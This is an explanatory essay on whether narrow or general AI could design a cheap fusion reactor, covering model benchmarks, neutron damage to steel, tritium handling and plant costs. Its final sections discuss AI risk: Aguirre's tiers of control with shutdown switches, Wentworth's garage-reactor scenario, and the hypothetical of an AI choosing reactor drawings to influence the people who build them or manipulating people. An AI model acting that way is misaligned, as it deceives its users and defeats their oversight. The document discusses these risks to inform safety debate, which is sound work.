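That work also makes a fairer comparison by measuring the same models before and after specialised training. On the 2025 problems, with one attempt each, a small model rose from 21.7 to 48.5 percent of the points, overtaking a far larger model that had not yet been specialised and scored 45.5 percent. The larger model gained only about five points from its own, shorter training. The general model GLM 5.2 scored 66.0 percent without any such training. Specialisation was an efficient way to make a small model good at one thing, but it relied on solutions written by another general model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scored 55.3 percent.

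### From AlphaProof to general mathematicians

In mathematics, too, general systems outscored specialised ones within a year. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in the formal language Lean, solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A companion program for geometry solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold. People first had to translate the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days. In July 2025 general reasoning models from Google and OpenAI read that year's problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limit, and each scored 35.

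FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, collected by the research institute Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) puts the best score on its hardest tier at about 5 percent when that tier launched in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and then solved the last problem that no AI system had yet solved. The two scores come from different versions of the test, because Epoch AI had meanwhile corrected errors affecting 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, June 2026). Even a score based on definite answers can therefore be unreliable until someone checks the answers.

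On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by a model it has not released. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October 2026), many come with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warns that results without them could contain errors. A Lean proof shows that the formal statement holds, but mathematicians still have to check that the statement means what the manuscript claims and whether the result is new. Because the model is unreleased, people outside OpenAI can't test how well it does at anything else.

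General models did benefit from their breadth, because they could search the literature. Noahpinion's *Superintelligence is already here, today* reports that AI tools helped move about 100 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems from unsolved to solved over several months, mostly by finding relevant results in the literature. A prover that reads only Lean could not have searched ordinary papers. The counterexamples to Grad's conjecture also drew on earlier work, since they began from a field published in 1968.

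### Scientific models on the same tests

Several groups have compared general language models with versions trained specially for science. *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) tested both kinds on questions about real experiments. The 24 general models averaged 37.3 percent accuracy, while the four specialised ones averaged 25.0 percent and the best of them reached 29.0 percent. *SciTrust 2.0* (2025) also found general models ahead on most tests of scientific knowledge, and further ahead on logic.

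These comparisons favour the general models because the specialised ones were mostly built on weaker or older networks. Galactica, one of the specialised models in *SciTrust 2.0*, is from 2022, while the general models it was compared with are from 2025. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (2026) gives the same warning about its own results. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of reasoning models in many fields, however, reports that small specialised models often beat much larger general ones at the tasks the small models were built for. Both findings can be true, since a model tuned for one chemical task may be excellent at it but do poorly on a broad science exam.

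All these specialised models are still language models, and much broader than AlphaFold. A more revealing experiment is to train a general language model to predict protein structures, as Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) did in *Calpha*. The language model processes the sequence and passes its internal state to a separate, specially trained network that produces the coordinates. This works, though less well on long chains. The training also lowered the model's accuracy on 350 general questions from 77.4 to 70.3 percent, or 25 fewer correct answers.

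Biologists hope that such a model will also explain what a protein does, which AlphaFold cannot. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that first folds a protein and then answers questions about its function. It also cites tests in which some earlier models relied on the text accompanying a protein rather than on the protein itself. A general model can therefore answer a question about a protein correctly while making little use of the protein itself. A fusion company should check for the same fault by changing the physics in a question while keeping its wording.

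### Data, scores and descriptions

AlphaFold and GraphCast both had plentiful data about the real world, a reliable score, and a fixed way of describing every candidate. The score was reliable because a later measurement showed how far each prediction was wrong. AlphaFold described each candidate as a list of atomic positions, and GraphCast used a grid of temperatures and winds. GNoME had plenty of calculated data and a fixed description, but its score left out disorder, and chemists have disputed its results ever since.

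Reliable scores make automation easier for general models as well as specialised ones. Programs pass or fail hidden tests, and the proof checker Lean accepts or rejects proofs. OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that measured the result of each experiment, and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent, according to Noahpinion. General models overtook specialised ones where people state problems in ordinary language and each new problem may need a different method. Weather data always arrive on the same grid, so a forecaster gains little from a model that can also do unrelated tasks.

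People remember AlphaFold because it worked, so famous cases may give too favourable a picture of projects that meet the three conditions. Suppose 100 projects met all three and ten succeeded, while every project that didn't meet them failed. All the famous successes would meet the conditions, but a new project that met them would still have only a 10 percent chance of success. The successes may also share features unrelated to these conditions. AlphaFold, GNoME, GraphCast and AlphaProof all came from the same company, which has highly skilled staff and a great deal of computing power.

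Failures are therefore more informative about the conditions. In 2021 Michael Roberts and colleagues examined 62 studies that had trained specialised systems to detect or assess COVID-19 from chest scans, and judged none of them fit for clinical use. Many had poor data. Some used scans of young children as examples of patients without the disease, so a network could score well by telling children from adults. Di Gianluca and colleagues' experiment is also useful because they reported all 34 attempts. Both cases support the view that bad data or an incomplete score ruins a specialised system, but neither shows how often good data and a good score would be enough.

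AlphaFold's success in predicting protein structures shows that a narrow AI system can produce a major scientific result. One success is enough to show this, however many failures went unreported. How strongly it suggests that a narrow system could also design a reactor depends on how closely reactor design resembles protein folding.

### Reactor design against the three conditions

Physicists have simulated hundreds of thousands of stellarators, so data on plasma shapes are plentiful. These data are computed, like GNoME's energies, rather than measured, like the structures in the Protein Data Bank. There are no measurements of complete fusion power plants. Records from existing tokamaks help with control and heat loss, but the cyclone experiment shows the risk of relying on a network beyond the range of its data.

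Predictions become less accurate as the task gets larger. Computer codes calculate magnetic fields very accurately and turbulence less accurately, and the price of electricity depends on repairs and construction that nobody has experience of. Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but ITER's designers will have to wait until 2039 to find out whether it can produce the plasma it was built for.

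The third condition holds for a stellarator's surface, but changing the 80 numbers that describe it can't add a flowing liquid-metal wall. As with systems codes, a longer description can't include a part that nobody has thought of, so a narrow optimiser would be well suited to refining a known type of plant but not to inventing a new one. A general model could propose such a part in words or write code to describe it, but somebody would then have to find out whether it works.

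## What has to be built and tested, and where the cost comes from

Nobody knows how long a steel wall would last in front of a burning plasma, because no machine has exposed steel to enough fusion neutrons to find out. Some people think the lack of such experiments, along with the labour of manufacturing the parts, is the real obstacle to cheap fusion. If so, neither a narrow system nor a general one could design a cheap reactor by computation alone. How far they are right depends on how much the missing facts affect the price and whether anyone could calculate them from known physics.

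### Steel in front of a plasma

When a 14 MeV neutron hits an iron atom, it knocks the atom out of its place in the crystal, and that atom knocks out others. Engineers measure the damage in displacements per atom, or dpa. At 50 dpa, each atom in the steel has been knocked out of place 50 times on average. Most atoms settle into a regular position again, but the remaining defects make the metal swell and turn brittle. Fusion neutrons also break up some nuclei and produce helium, which collects in bubbles. In the steels that designers favour, fusion neutrons produce at least ten times as much helium per displacement as the slower neutrons in a fission reactor.

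Decades of fission data are therefore only a partial guide. But most testing so far has used fission reactors or low-energy neutron sources, according to Commercial Fusion's *Europe commits 202m to fusion materials research*. Macias (2026) told a conference in June that researchers do not yet fully understand how materials will behave under a fusion reactor's neutrons (*Status and Recent Developments of IFMIF-DONES*).

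The main planned remedy is IFMIF-DONES, a test facility near Granada in Spain. It will fire a beam of deuterium nuclei at a curtain of liquid lithium, producing neutrons with a broad energy peak around 14 MeV. Królas (2024) gives its targets as 20 dpa in two and a half years for 300 cubic centimetres of samples, and 50 dpa in three and a half years for 100 cubic centimetres. The second target is about 14 dpa a year. At one megawatt of neutron power per square metre, a plant's wall takes about 10 dpa in a year of full running. A compact plant may put twice that power on its wall, in which case the wall would accumulate damage faster than the test samples.

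IFMIF-DONES reports that construction is under way. The European Union is paying €202 million, a quarter of the construction cost, but Nuclear Engineering International's *Green light for IFMIF-DONES* gives no date for the first irradiation. If irradiation began in 2034, the first samples damaged to 50 dpa would come out in 2037 or 2038. Researchers can cause damage faster with beams of protons or heavier ions, but these reach only a thin layer of metal and set off different nuclear reactions than neutrons do. According to Jacobs's *After 70 years of false starts, fusion energy is finally gaining momentum*, a materials laboratory that MIT launched in mid-2025 is meant to combine basic research with large-scale testing.

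### Fuel, exhaust and repair

Researchers can calculate fairly well how much tritium a blanket should breed. They have put small mock-ups in front of neutron generators and measured roughly the amounts they expected. But no one has extracted tritium continuously from a full blanket around a burning plasma. ITER is due to carry a few test modules, but it will not begin deuterium-tritium operation until 2039, and the modules will not breed enough tritium to fuel it.

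Extraction and recycling matter because only a small part of the tritium in a plasma burns before the pumps remove the rest. If that part is 1 percent, a plant with one gigawatt of fusion power burns 153 grams a day and has to pump out and purify about 15 kilograms a day. The plant needs 15 kilograms on hand if purification takes a day, which is a large part of the world's civilian stock, but only 2.6 kilograms if it takes four hours. A plant that breeds 1.10 tritium nuclei for each one burned has 5.6 kilograms a year to spare. Ignoring decay, it could supply a second plant's starting stock after 33 months with one-day purification, or after less than six months with four-hour purification.

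The heat leaving a tokamak's plasma follows the magnetic field to a set of armoured plates called the divertor. With a gain of 20, the one-gigawatt plant has to remove 250 megawatts this way, 200 from the helium nuclei and 50 from outside heating. If it all lands on two five-centimetre-wide strips around a ring with a radius of six metres, the load is 66 megawatts per square metre. Water-cooled tungsten can take about 10 continuously. The designer has to make the edge of the plasma radiate about 85 percent of the heat before it reaches the plates, usually by adding a little neon or a similar gas, without cooling the core too much. Existing tokamaks can do this at lower power, and Italy is building a tokamak called DTT mainly to study the problem.

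Repair is difficult because the neutrons make the structure radioactive, so machines have to do the work by remote control. If a wall lasts two years and takes six months to replace, the plant can run at most 80 percent of the time. If replacement takes a year, that falls to 67 percent. Nobody has yet replaced a full breeding blanket, so the designer has to guess how long it will take.

### If the fusion core cost nothing

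Most of the cost of fusion electricity is the cost of building the plant. The owner repays the money in equal yearly instalments, and for each dollar borrowed the instalment is

i × (1 + i)ⁿ / ((1 + i)ⁿ − 1)

where i is the interest rate and n the number of years. At 8 percent over 30 years, this comes to 8.9 cents. A plant that costs $5,000 per kilowatt therefore has to earn $444 a year for each kilowatt. If it runs 85 percent of the time, a kilowatt yields 7.45 megawatt-hours a year, so capital alone costs about $60 per megawatt-hour. Suppose the fusion core were 30 percent of the capital and somebody supplied it for nothing. The remaining capital would still cost about $42.

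Published breakdowns give a share close to that. *A costing framework for fusion power plants* (Woodruff, 2026) describes cost models developed for ARPA-E, an American government agency that funds energy research. Its worked example is a $2.2 billion plant with a net output of 637 megawatts. The fusion machine makes up 20 percent of the capital cost, or 31 percent with its heat-transfer, fuel and control systems. For MARS, a magnetic machine designed in the 1980s, the share including those systems was 29 percent. The example plant sells electricity at $55 per megawatt-hour, of which $39 covers capital. If the fusion machine were free, the price would fall to about $47. If the supporting systems were free too, it would fall to $43.

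These shares are approximate and may be a few points too low, because the items listed under direct costs add up to 58 percent of the total, while the table gives 71. Woodruff's example also compresses its fuel with plasma jets and has no magnets, whereas magnets took 24 percent of the capital in MARS. A free core would also reduce financing and insurance costs, but the costs of turbines, buildings and cooling would remain, as would owner's costs. Woodruff finds that costs outside the core dominate for many concepts.

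Reusing an old power station could cut those costs. Type One Energy, an American company, plans a prototype stellarator at a retired coal plant in Tennessee, and told POWER, a trade magazine, that such sites offer land, cooling water and a grid connection. Woodruff's framework can also model fusion plants that reuse a coal station's turbines. In his example, the turbines, electrical equipment and cooling make up 14 percent of the capital cost, so reusing all of them would save about two-thirds as much as getting the fusion machine for free. An optimiser that varies only the plasma and its coils could not find this saving.

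In the $5,000 example, lowering the interest rate from 8 to 5 percent cuts the capital cost from $60 to $44 per megawatt-hour, which saves nearly as much as getting the core for free. Lenders charge less for machines that have worked elsewhere, so a demonstration plant could reduce the price without any change to the design.

### How a better core could still matter

A designer who improves the magnets changes only part of the bill. Lindley, Roulstone and colleagues (2023), in *Can Fusion Energy be cost-competitive and commercially viable?*, take the cost of magnets to grow with

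(B² × V)^0.6

where B is the magnetic field and V the volume of the plasma. At a fixed beta, fusion power grows with B⁴ × V. If the power stays the same, V can shrink with the fourth power of the field, and B² × V then falls with its square. A field 10 percent stronger makes the magnets about 11 percent cheaper. If magnets are 24 percent of the capital, the whole plant becomes 2.6 percent cheaper, or $1.60 per megawatt-hour in the $5,000 example. The smaller machine saves something on other parts too, as long as its wall survives the extra neutrons.

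But a better core could save more than the free-core calculation suggests, because the core largely determines how often the plant runs. If the $5,000 plant runs 60 percent of the time instead of 85, its capital cost rises from $59 to $84 per megawatt-hour, which is more than a free core would save. Lindley and colleagues attribute the high cost of early tokamak designs to pulsed operation, frequent replacement of parts inside the vessel, and inefficient conversion of heat into electricity. They recommend that developers concentrate on availability and efficiency.

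*Criteria for the economic viability of fusion power plants*, by Whyte, Lo and colleagues, includes component durability in a general test of viability. The test compares the money a plant earns with the money it spends, per unit area of the surface that captures the fusion energy, so the result doesn't depend on the plant's size. Dennis Whyte co-founded Commonwealth Fusion Systems, and he and Andrew Lo co-founded a firm that advises on fusion investment, according to MIT News' *MIT researchers tackle the economic realities of fusion power* (2026).

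A rough calculation shows why such a test should include durability. Steel that survives 100 dpa of neutron damage can absorb about ten megawatt-years of neutron energy per square metre, which a plant with 40 percent efficiency turns into about 35,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. If replacing each square metre costs $350,000, the wall adds $10 to the cost of a megawatt-hour. If the steel fails at 50 dpa, the wall adds $20, not counting the cost of extra downtime. An AI system could design a wall that is quick to replace, but it would still need to know how much damage the steel can survive.

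### Prices now and prices promised

In 2025 the investment bank Lazard estimated that unsubsidised electricity from new American plants costs roughly $40 to $85 per megawatt-hour for large solar farms and onshore wind, and $140 to $220 for fission. Fusion's supporters reply that solar and wind need storage and back-up. Lindley and colleagues estimate that this adds about $30 per megawatt-hour when variable renewables supply half the electricity, and $50 when they supply three-quarters. They think fusion must cost at most $80 to $100 to compete after 2040, a cost they believe Western fission could reach if companies built many identical plants. Bob Mumgaard of Commonwealth Fusion Systems sets a harder target of around $50 for broad adoption, according to POWER.

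Most estimates for early plants are far above these targets. For *Too cheap to meter?*, Böhnlein, Böse and colleagues (2026) collected cost assumptions from 56 studies and ran 10,000 simulations for each type of plant. The median price for magnetic fusion was $207 for a first plant and $115 for a tenth, in 2018 dollars. Lindley and colleagues expect more than $150 from early tokamak designs, even after savings from repeated production. These are all forecasts, and most of the 56 studies appeared between 1985 and 2015, before the recent wave of private companies.

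The fall from the first plant to the tenth depends on the learning rate, x, which is the share by which costs drop each time the number of plants doubles:

cost of plant n = cost of first plant × (1 − x)^(log₂ n)

Böhnlein and colleagues calculate a learning rate of 19.5 percent for magnetic fusion from their sources. Fission's learning rate has been 2 to 15 percent in some countries, and elsewhere its costs have risen as companies built more plants. The average for a first magnetic plant in those fusion sources is $12,592 per kilowatt. At that price, with the same interest rate, lifetime and availability as the $5,000 example, the first plant's capital costs $150 per megawatt-hour.

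| Learning rate | Capital cost at the tenth plant, per MWh | Plants needed to halve the first plant's capital cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | $140 | about 21 billion |
| 8 percent | $114 | 318 |
| 15 percent | $88 | 19 |
| 19.5 percent | $73 | 9 |

Researchers at ETH Zurich, led by Lingxi Tang, recently asked experts what rate is realistic for fusion. Press reports put the answer at 2 to 8 percent, but Böhnlein and colleagues cite the same study for 8 to 20 percent. The lower range fits better with Tang's statement, in IET's *Fusion power may struggle to compete with renewables on cost*, that earlier assumptions are far from a sensible range.

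*The Economics of Fusion Energy* (Killeen, 2026), a student project at Duke University, gives a much more optimistic estimate. It projects that the median price will fall from $313 for a first plant to $45 for a mature one, which would compete with large solar and wind farms. At a learning rate of 15 percent on the whole price, that drop would take about 3,900 plants.

The cost of small reactors may fall faster because companies build more of them. Lindley and colleagues assume that capital costs fall 10 percent each time the number of units built doubles, so the tenth large reactor costs 30 percent less than the first. It takes 75 small reactors to match the capacity of those ten, and the 75th costs 48 percent less than the first. But small reactors start at a higher cost per kilowatt, and the extra saving may only offset that. Choosing between large and small reactors requires knowledge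 of factories and customers as well as plasma, and the best evidence will come from the first few plants.

### Apples, webcams and steel

Could a sufficiently intelligent system work out the missing facts without the experiments? In *That Alien Message* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that people extract far less from their evidence than they could. In his story, humanity receives a signal at one bit a second. Within five hours, people notice that it nearly repeats after 16,384 bits, and they begin to infer its format by seeing which groups of bits resemble one another. He also claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

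titotal, a blogger and computational physicist, wrote a detailed critique of the claim, and the size of the effect supports the critics. At 30 frames a second, an apple dropped at the first frame has fallen about two centimetres by the third. Near the Earth's surface, relativity changes Newton's prediction by something like one part in a billion. Over two centimetres, that is a fraction of the width of an atom, while one pixel of the picture might cover a millimetre. The rule for updating beliefs on evidence shows what follows:

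P(A | data) / P(B | data) = P(A) / P(B) × P(data | A) / P(data | B)

If theories A and B predict the same three frames, the last ratio is 1, so the frames don't favour either theory, however intelligent the reasoner is.

In a discussion at Understanding AI, one reader defended Yudkowsky by arguing that Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, which is strange on reflection, and that Einstein relied heavily on thought experiments. Another reader replied that three frames of passive observation can't establish much. Both can be right, because Yudkowsky claimed only that the superintelligence would consider general relativity as a hypothesis. For a reactor designer, thinking of the right hypothesis is not enough. Suppose two models of a steel agree with every measurement from fission reactors, but one predicts that a fusion wall will last three years and the other predicts ten. Finding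 out which is right requires irradiating the steel with suitable neutrons.

The case for intelligence is stronger for steel than for the apple in one respect, because physicists already know the laws that govern atoms in a metal, so a computer could in principle calculate the damage. In practice, a cubic centimetre of iron contains about 8 × 10²² atoms, and simulating five years of their motion one femtosecond at a time would take 1.6 × 10²³ steps. Every usable model leaves out most of this detail. A very capable system might find much better approximations than people have, which would save real experiments. Somebody would still have to test those approximations against irradiated steel before relying on them for a billion-dollar plant.

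A designer can also reduce the need for accurate prediction. One comment in the same discussion points out that fast control can substitute for it, as when a tokamak's controller corrects a drifting plasma. The equivalent for a wall is making it easy to inspect and replace. If removing a panel takes a week instead of six months, a wrong estimate of its lifetime costs much less. Such a design might be worth more than a better theory of the steel, and a designer could work out much of it by thinking alone.

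### Choosing better experiments

Intelligence can also reduce the number of experiments needed. At NIF, an ignition-class shot takes several days to set up and carry out, according to the American Nuclear Society's *In transition*, so avoiding a pointless shot saves days. Mumgaard claims that a detailed computer model of SPARC, called a digital twin, will compress years of experiments into weeks. That is a company's forecast, and the model can only simulate effects its builders included.

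The best measured saving in testing time comes from batteries. As with reactor walls, engineers want to know how long they last. In 2020 Peter Attia and colleagues used a narrow program to look for fast-charging schedules that give a battery a long life. It predicted each battery's lifetime from its first 100 charges and chose which schedules to try next. It found good ones among 224 candidates in 16 days, whereas testing every candidate to the end would have taken more than 500. The program could predict lifetimes early because it had learned from an earlier set of batteries that researchers had run until they failed. There is no comparable set of reactor walls that have failed under fusion neutrons.

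Fusion has a smaller success of this kind. In 2017 Edward Baltz and colleagues, from Google and the fusion company now called TAE Technologies, reported using an algorithm to help tune a plasma experiment. The algorithm suggested changes to the settings, and a human operator judged which of two results was better. This led them to an unexpected way of running the machine that cut the rate of energy loss by more than half. They did not run a comparable set of experiments without the algorithm, so the number of experimental runs it saved is unknown.

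Space will be scarce at IFMIF-DONES, as well as time. If each sample and its holder take up one cubic centimetre, the larger test volume has room for 300. Testing five alloys at five temperatures, with four kinds of mechanical test and three repeats of each, would fill it. Suppose a programme needs three rounds of irradiation to 50 dpa, each lasting three and a half years, and researchers spend a year after each round examining the samples and planning the next steps. The programme would take 13.5 years. An AI system that did the examining and planning instantly would shorten it to 10.5 years. One that chose the samples well enough to need only two rounds would shorten it to nine, even if researchers still spent a year after each. A system that did both would still need seven years for irradiation.

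## Whether a narrow reactor designer would be safer

A fusion project might lose little time by using narrow AI, because steel samples take just as long to irradiate whether a narrow system or a general one chose them. Many people would accept a much longer delay because they expect narrow systems to be safer. They are usually worried about AI systems that pursue goals of their own. It is less clear that narrowness reduces the risk of a system causing harm by giving people exactly what they asked for.

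### Where autonomy, generality and intelligence meet

In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that the worst dangers come from systems that combine autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and the ability to adapt), and intelligence (competence at mental tasks). Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence includes both competence and breadth, but Aguirre separates them, so a chess program can be highly intelligent in his sense without being general. Humans have all three properties, and he thinks a machine that had them at the level of the best human experts could replace people wholesale and would be impossible to control. He wants governments to stop companies from building one.

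Aguirre would still allow many other systems. He worries least about those with only one of the properties, such as a bot that bids in auctions, a small language model, or DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Systems with two are more useful but need careful management. He calls the permitted systems "Tool AI" and compares them to a chainsaw, which can injure its user but isn't dangerous in the way a pet tiger is. According to the chapter *Engineering the future*, better nuclear physics doesn't require an AI nuclear physicist, because human ones already exist and could use better tools. He accepts that some benefits would come later, but thinks the wait is worthwhile because people could still build general AI once they knew how to control it.

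His rules would barely affect a small reactor designer. He would cap the training of any model at 10²⁷ arithmetic operations. By his figures, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ and AlphaFold about a hundred-thousandth of that, so training a reactor designer of AlphaFold's size would take about one five-millionth of the cap. He would also make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if nobody had been careless. A developer could avoid strict liability by showing that a system is weak, narrow or passive (able to do very little without direct human involvement).

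Aguirre also proposes tiers of regulation, based on how many of the properties a system has. Many of the requirements involve a safety case, which is a documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Fusion systems would probably fall into the tiers like this:

| System | Strong in | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Coil optimiser | Intelligence | None for training; possibly a safety case before use |
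| Plasma controller in a power plant | Intelligence and autonomy | Registration before training; a safety case and independent audits before use |
| General-purpose model that only answers designers' questions | Intelligence and generality | The same as for the plasma controller |
| General-purpose model that runs a whole design project | All three | Government approval before training; a safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk of major harm, and a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |

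Aguirre uses "narrow" to mean narrow in competence. A system qualifies if its makers designed and trained it for a fixed and quite limited range of tasks. A general-purpose model used only for reactor design would not qualify.

Aguirre warns that the properties are hard to keep apart, because pushing one of them very far tends to increase the others. Yudkowsky, and Gillen and Barnett, make the related argument that training for hard science tends to produce goal-directed systems. Aguirre also observes that driving looks like a narrow task, but doing it reliably requires extensive knowledge of the world. Plant design may be similar, in which case an AI plant designer that engineers could trust might know too much to count as narrow.

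Aguirre thinks an expert virology system should probably go in a higher tier even if it is narrow and passive, because its subject is dangerous. A program whose reactor designs had a dangerous second use would belong there too, but a regulator could put it there only if someone had noticed that use.

### A reactor in the garage

In *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020), AI safety researcher John Wentworth imagines someone asking GPT-N, a hypothetical successor to GPT-3, to design a cheap, simple fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The generator works as advertised, and its owner shares the plans online. The owner never thinks to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a weapon. GPT-N would have said yes, but the original request did not call for that information. Other people eventually work this out, after the plans have spread widely.

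GPT-N is narrow only in its use. It could answer the question about weapons, but its user asks only for a reactor. Under Aguirre's rules, it would probably count as general and intelligent but passive, so it would need independent audits before release. An auditor might have thought to ask about weapons, but the rules would not guarantee it.

Wentworth uses the scenario to argue that a tool is only as safe as the person using it. With a table saw this is usually good enough, because anyone can see what the blade would do to a finger. But powerful AI is most valuable for problems that are too complicated for people to reason through, and those are the problems whose dangers people are least likely to foresee, so they won't know which questions to ask. He concludes that a system isn't safe if its safety depends on its users asking the right questions.

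He also rejects the idea of making AI safe by limiting it to actions that people can undo. Nobody can take back information once it has spread, and an AI system that shared no information would be of little use.

Wentworth infers unforeseeable dangers from complicated designs a little too quickly. No engineer could work out the best shape for a stellarator coil by hand, but engineers know the main hazards of any large superconducting magnet, such as the enormous forces on it and the energy it stores. A new coil shape rarely adds a new kind of hazard. The argument is much stronger for a machine that works in a way nobody has studied, as a garage reactor would have to.

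One commenter doubted that a system trained to predict human writing could produce such a design, since its training data would indicate that nobody had built a working reactor. If it did produce one, the commenter expected it to be about as careful as the people it imitated, or less. Even if 99 percent of the people who invented an easily weaponised reactor would notice the danger and keep quiet, a model asked to continue an article that begins with instructions for building one would imitate the 1 percent who would publish them.

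### Tools that do not work against their users

Another commenter thought Wentworth was attacking a claim nobody had made, that tool AI is inherently safe. The commenter pointed out that a knife isn't inherently safe either, and nobody would give one to a baby. In the commenter's view, the usual claim is only that tool AI would not work against people, which would avoid one important class of risks. The commenter was unsure whether even that is true.

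Wentworth replied with a story about an aeroplane, possibly the B-52 bomber, that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land. The solution was to put a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. He blames the aeroplane's design more than the pilots, and expects far worse mistakes with AI because the systems are much more complicated. In his view, either an AI system can't reason about things too complicated for people, and so lacks the main benefit of AI, or the system itself has to check that its outputs are safe.

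The two were largely discussing different dangers. The commenter's claim is plausible for systems with narrow competence. A coil optimiser has no information about people, so it cannot plot against them. Narrow competence also rules out some accidents. A program that can produce only coil shapes will not release self-replicating machines to build the reactor, or create another AI system that fills the universe with reactors, as a critic in *What are the known difficulties with this alignment approach* worried a reactor designer might.

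Limiting a system's outputs gives much weaker protection than limiting its abilities. A general system that can produce only reactor drawings might still choose the drawings for their effect on the people who build from them.

### Learning from accidents

The same commenter thought Wentworth was too pessimistic about human operators. Accident rates have probably been falling for centuries, as people have learned how accidents happen and taken more care with dangerous technology. Programmers already use software to find their mistakes, and large companies divide up the checking. The commenter expected AI systems to do most of the safety work eventually, but thought it was fine for people to do some of it until then.

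Wentworth compared relying on users to rolling dice. If a system's designers deal with a safety problem, they roll once, before anyone uses the system. If they leave it to users, every use is another roll, and some rolls will go badly. With a constant 1 percent chance of disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster in n years is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

which reaches 63 percent after a century. But the commenter's hope was that the risk would keep shrinking. If it starts at 1 percent and falls by a tenth every year, the yearly risks add up to

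0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.10

so the chance of a disaster stays below 10 percent however long people use the system.

Which calculation applies depends on whether people can learn in time. Investigators can study a plane crash and make the next plane safer. If somebody publishes a design that turns out to be a weapon, people learn of the mistake too late to undo it. They can still learn from smaller mistakes, but another comment in the thread gives a reason to expect this to be slow. It compares an AI system to a cockpit with many levers, switches and dials. A combination that usually extends the flaps might also retract the landing gear when some unrelated switch is in the wrong position, and there are far too many combinations to test.

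This dispute is mostly about how narrowly the AI system is used. A company that uses it only for reactors, and publishes nothing until specialists have reviewed it, takes fewer risks and gives people more chance to notice a problem before it becomes irreversible.

### A human inventor could make the same mistake

Other readers thought the scenario was about dangerous technology and hardly about AI. They argued that GPT-N gave its user what the user wanted, and that a human inventor who spent years on the same reactor and forgot to ask the same question would do the same damage. Another researcher later made this argument to Wentworth, adding that training courses for inventors and teams assigned to look for misuse would reduce the problem, but that no AI system could eliminate it, because AI systems overlook things too. Wentworth basically agreed that the story didn't depend on GPT-N. His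 point was that a system's ability to notice subtle problems should grow along with its ability to design things.

If the technology is the problem, the remedy is to control who can get it. Several commenters wanted developers to keep such models private or limit the models' capabilities. Aguirre wants strong restrictions on the public release of powerful models, like the restrictions on details of nuclear technology. The reply in the thread was that restricting access is necessary but not sufficient, because a small group of well-meaning people could ask for a reactor, fail to think of weapons, and publish the design themselves.

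This objection applies whichever of the four senses of "narrow" is meant, because it concerns the design and not the system that produced it. It is correct about the cause of the harm, but it omits how much faster a model could work than a human inventor. An inventor who works on a reactor for years has colleagues, suppliers and perhaps a regulator, any of whom might notice the danger. If a model produces the design in an afternoon, fewer people are likely to examine it before its owner shares the plans.

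### What a narrow system cannot warn about

GPT-N's user could have avoided the disaster by asking one more question. A system trained only on reactor simulations couldn't have answered it, because its training data would contain nothing about weapons. Such narrow training data would also leave it unable to warn about less dramatic dangers. For example, a program that scores blankets by the tritium they breed might choose a lot of beryllium, which multiplies neutrons. An ordinary language model could mention that beryllium dust causes a serious lung disease, but a neutron simulator could not.

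Engineers already know about beryllium, so in practice they would catch the problem. The dangerous cases are those where neither the engineers nor the program has the relevant knowledge. Inspecting the program's internal workings wouldn't reveal such a danger. Wentworth's 2022 post *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think* describes the general problem.

Narrow systems make other kinds of checking easier. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to argue that AI agents need more than a person in the loop. Someone who gives an agent a goal also lets it choose how to pursue that goal, and a small mistake can spread quickly through many connected systems. A coil optimiser has very little choice of this kind, so its users can check the coil without also having to check for side effects such as deleted files.

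Some of the remedies that commenters suggested for Wentworth's scenario would need a broader system. One commenter proposed a system that would keep discussing the reactor with its user and help only once it believed that the user understood and accepted what the reactor could do to society. Another possibility was an agent that infers people's values and concludes that they wouldn't want garage reactors if these endangered the world. The commenter who raised it warned that such an agent could become overconfident in a mistaken idea of those values, or manipulate people. A system that can foresee how society would misuse a reactor has much of the knowledge it would need to work against people, so using a broader system to prevent misuse brings back some of the risk that the system itself will cause harm.

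Aguirre suggests a compromise in which a developer divides limited computing power equally between general training and training in a narrow speciality. The resulting system would be superhuman in its speciality and have nearly human general intelligence. A company could also use separate systems, with a narrow program to design the reactor and a general-purpose model, with no power to act, to look for dangers in the finished design. The reviewing model would not need to be able to invent the reactor, but it would need to understand the design well enough to see what else the reactor could do.

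That is realistic for a new coil or blanket in a familiar type of plant, where human engineers can also follow the design. It would be much harder for a reactor that works on a new principle, and this is where Wentworth's argument is strongest. But a narrow optimiser is also least likely to invent that kind of reactor, since it searches among designs that people have already described.
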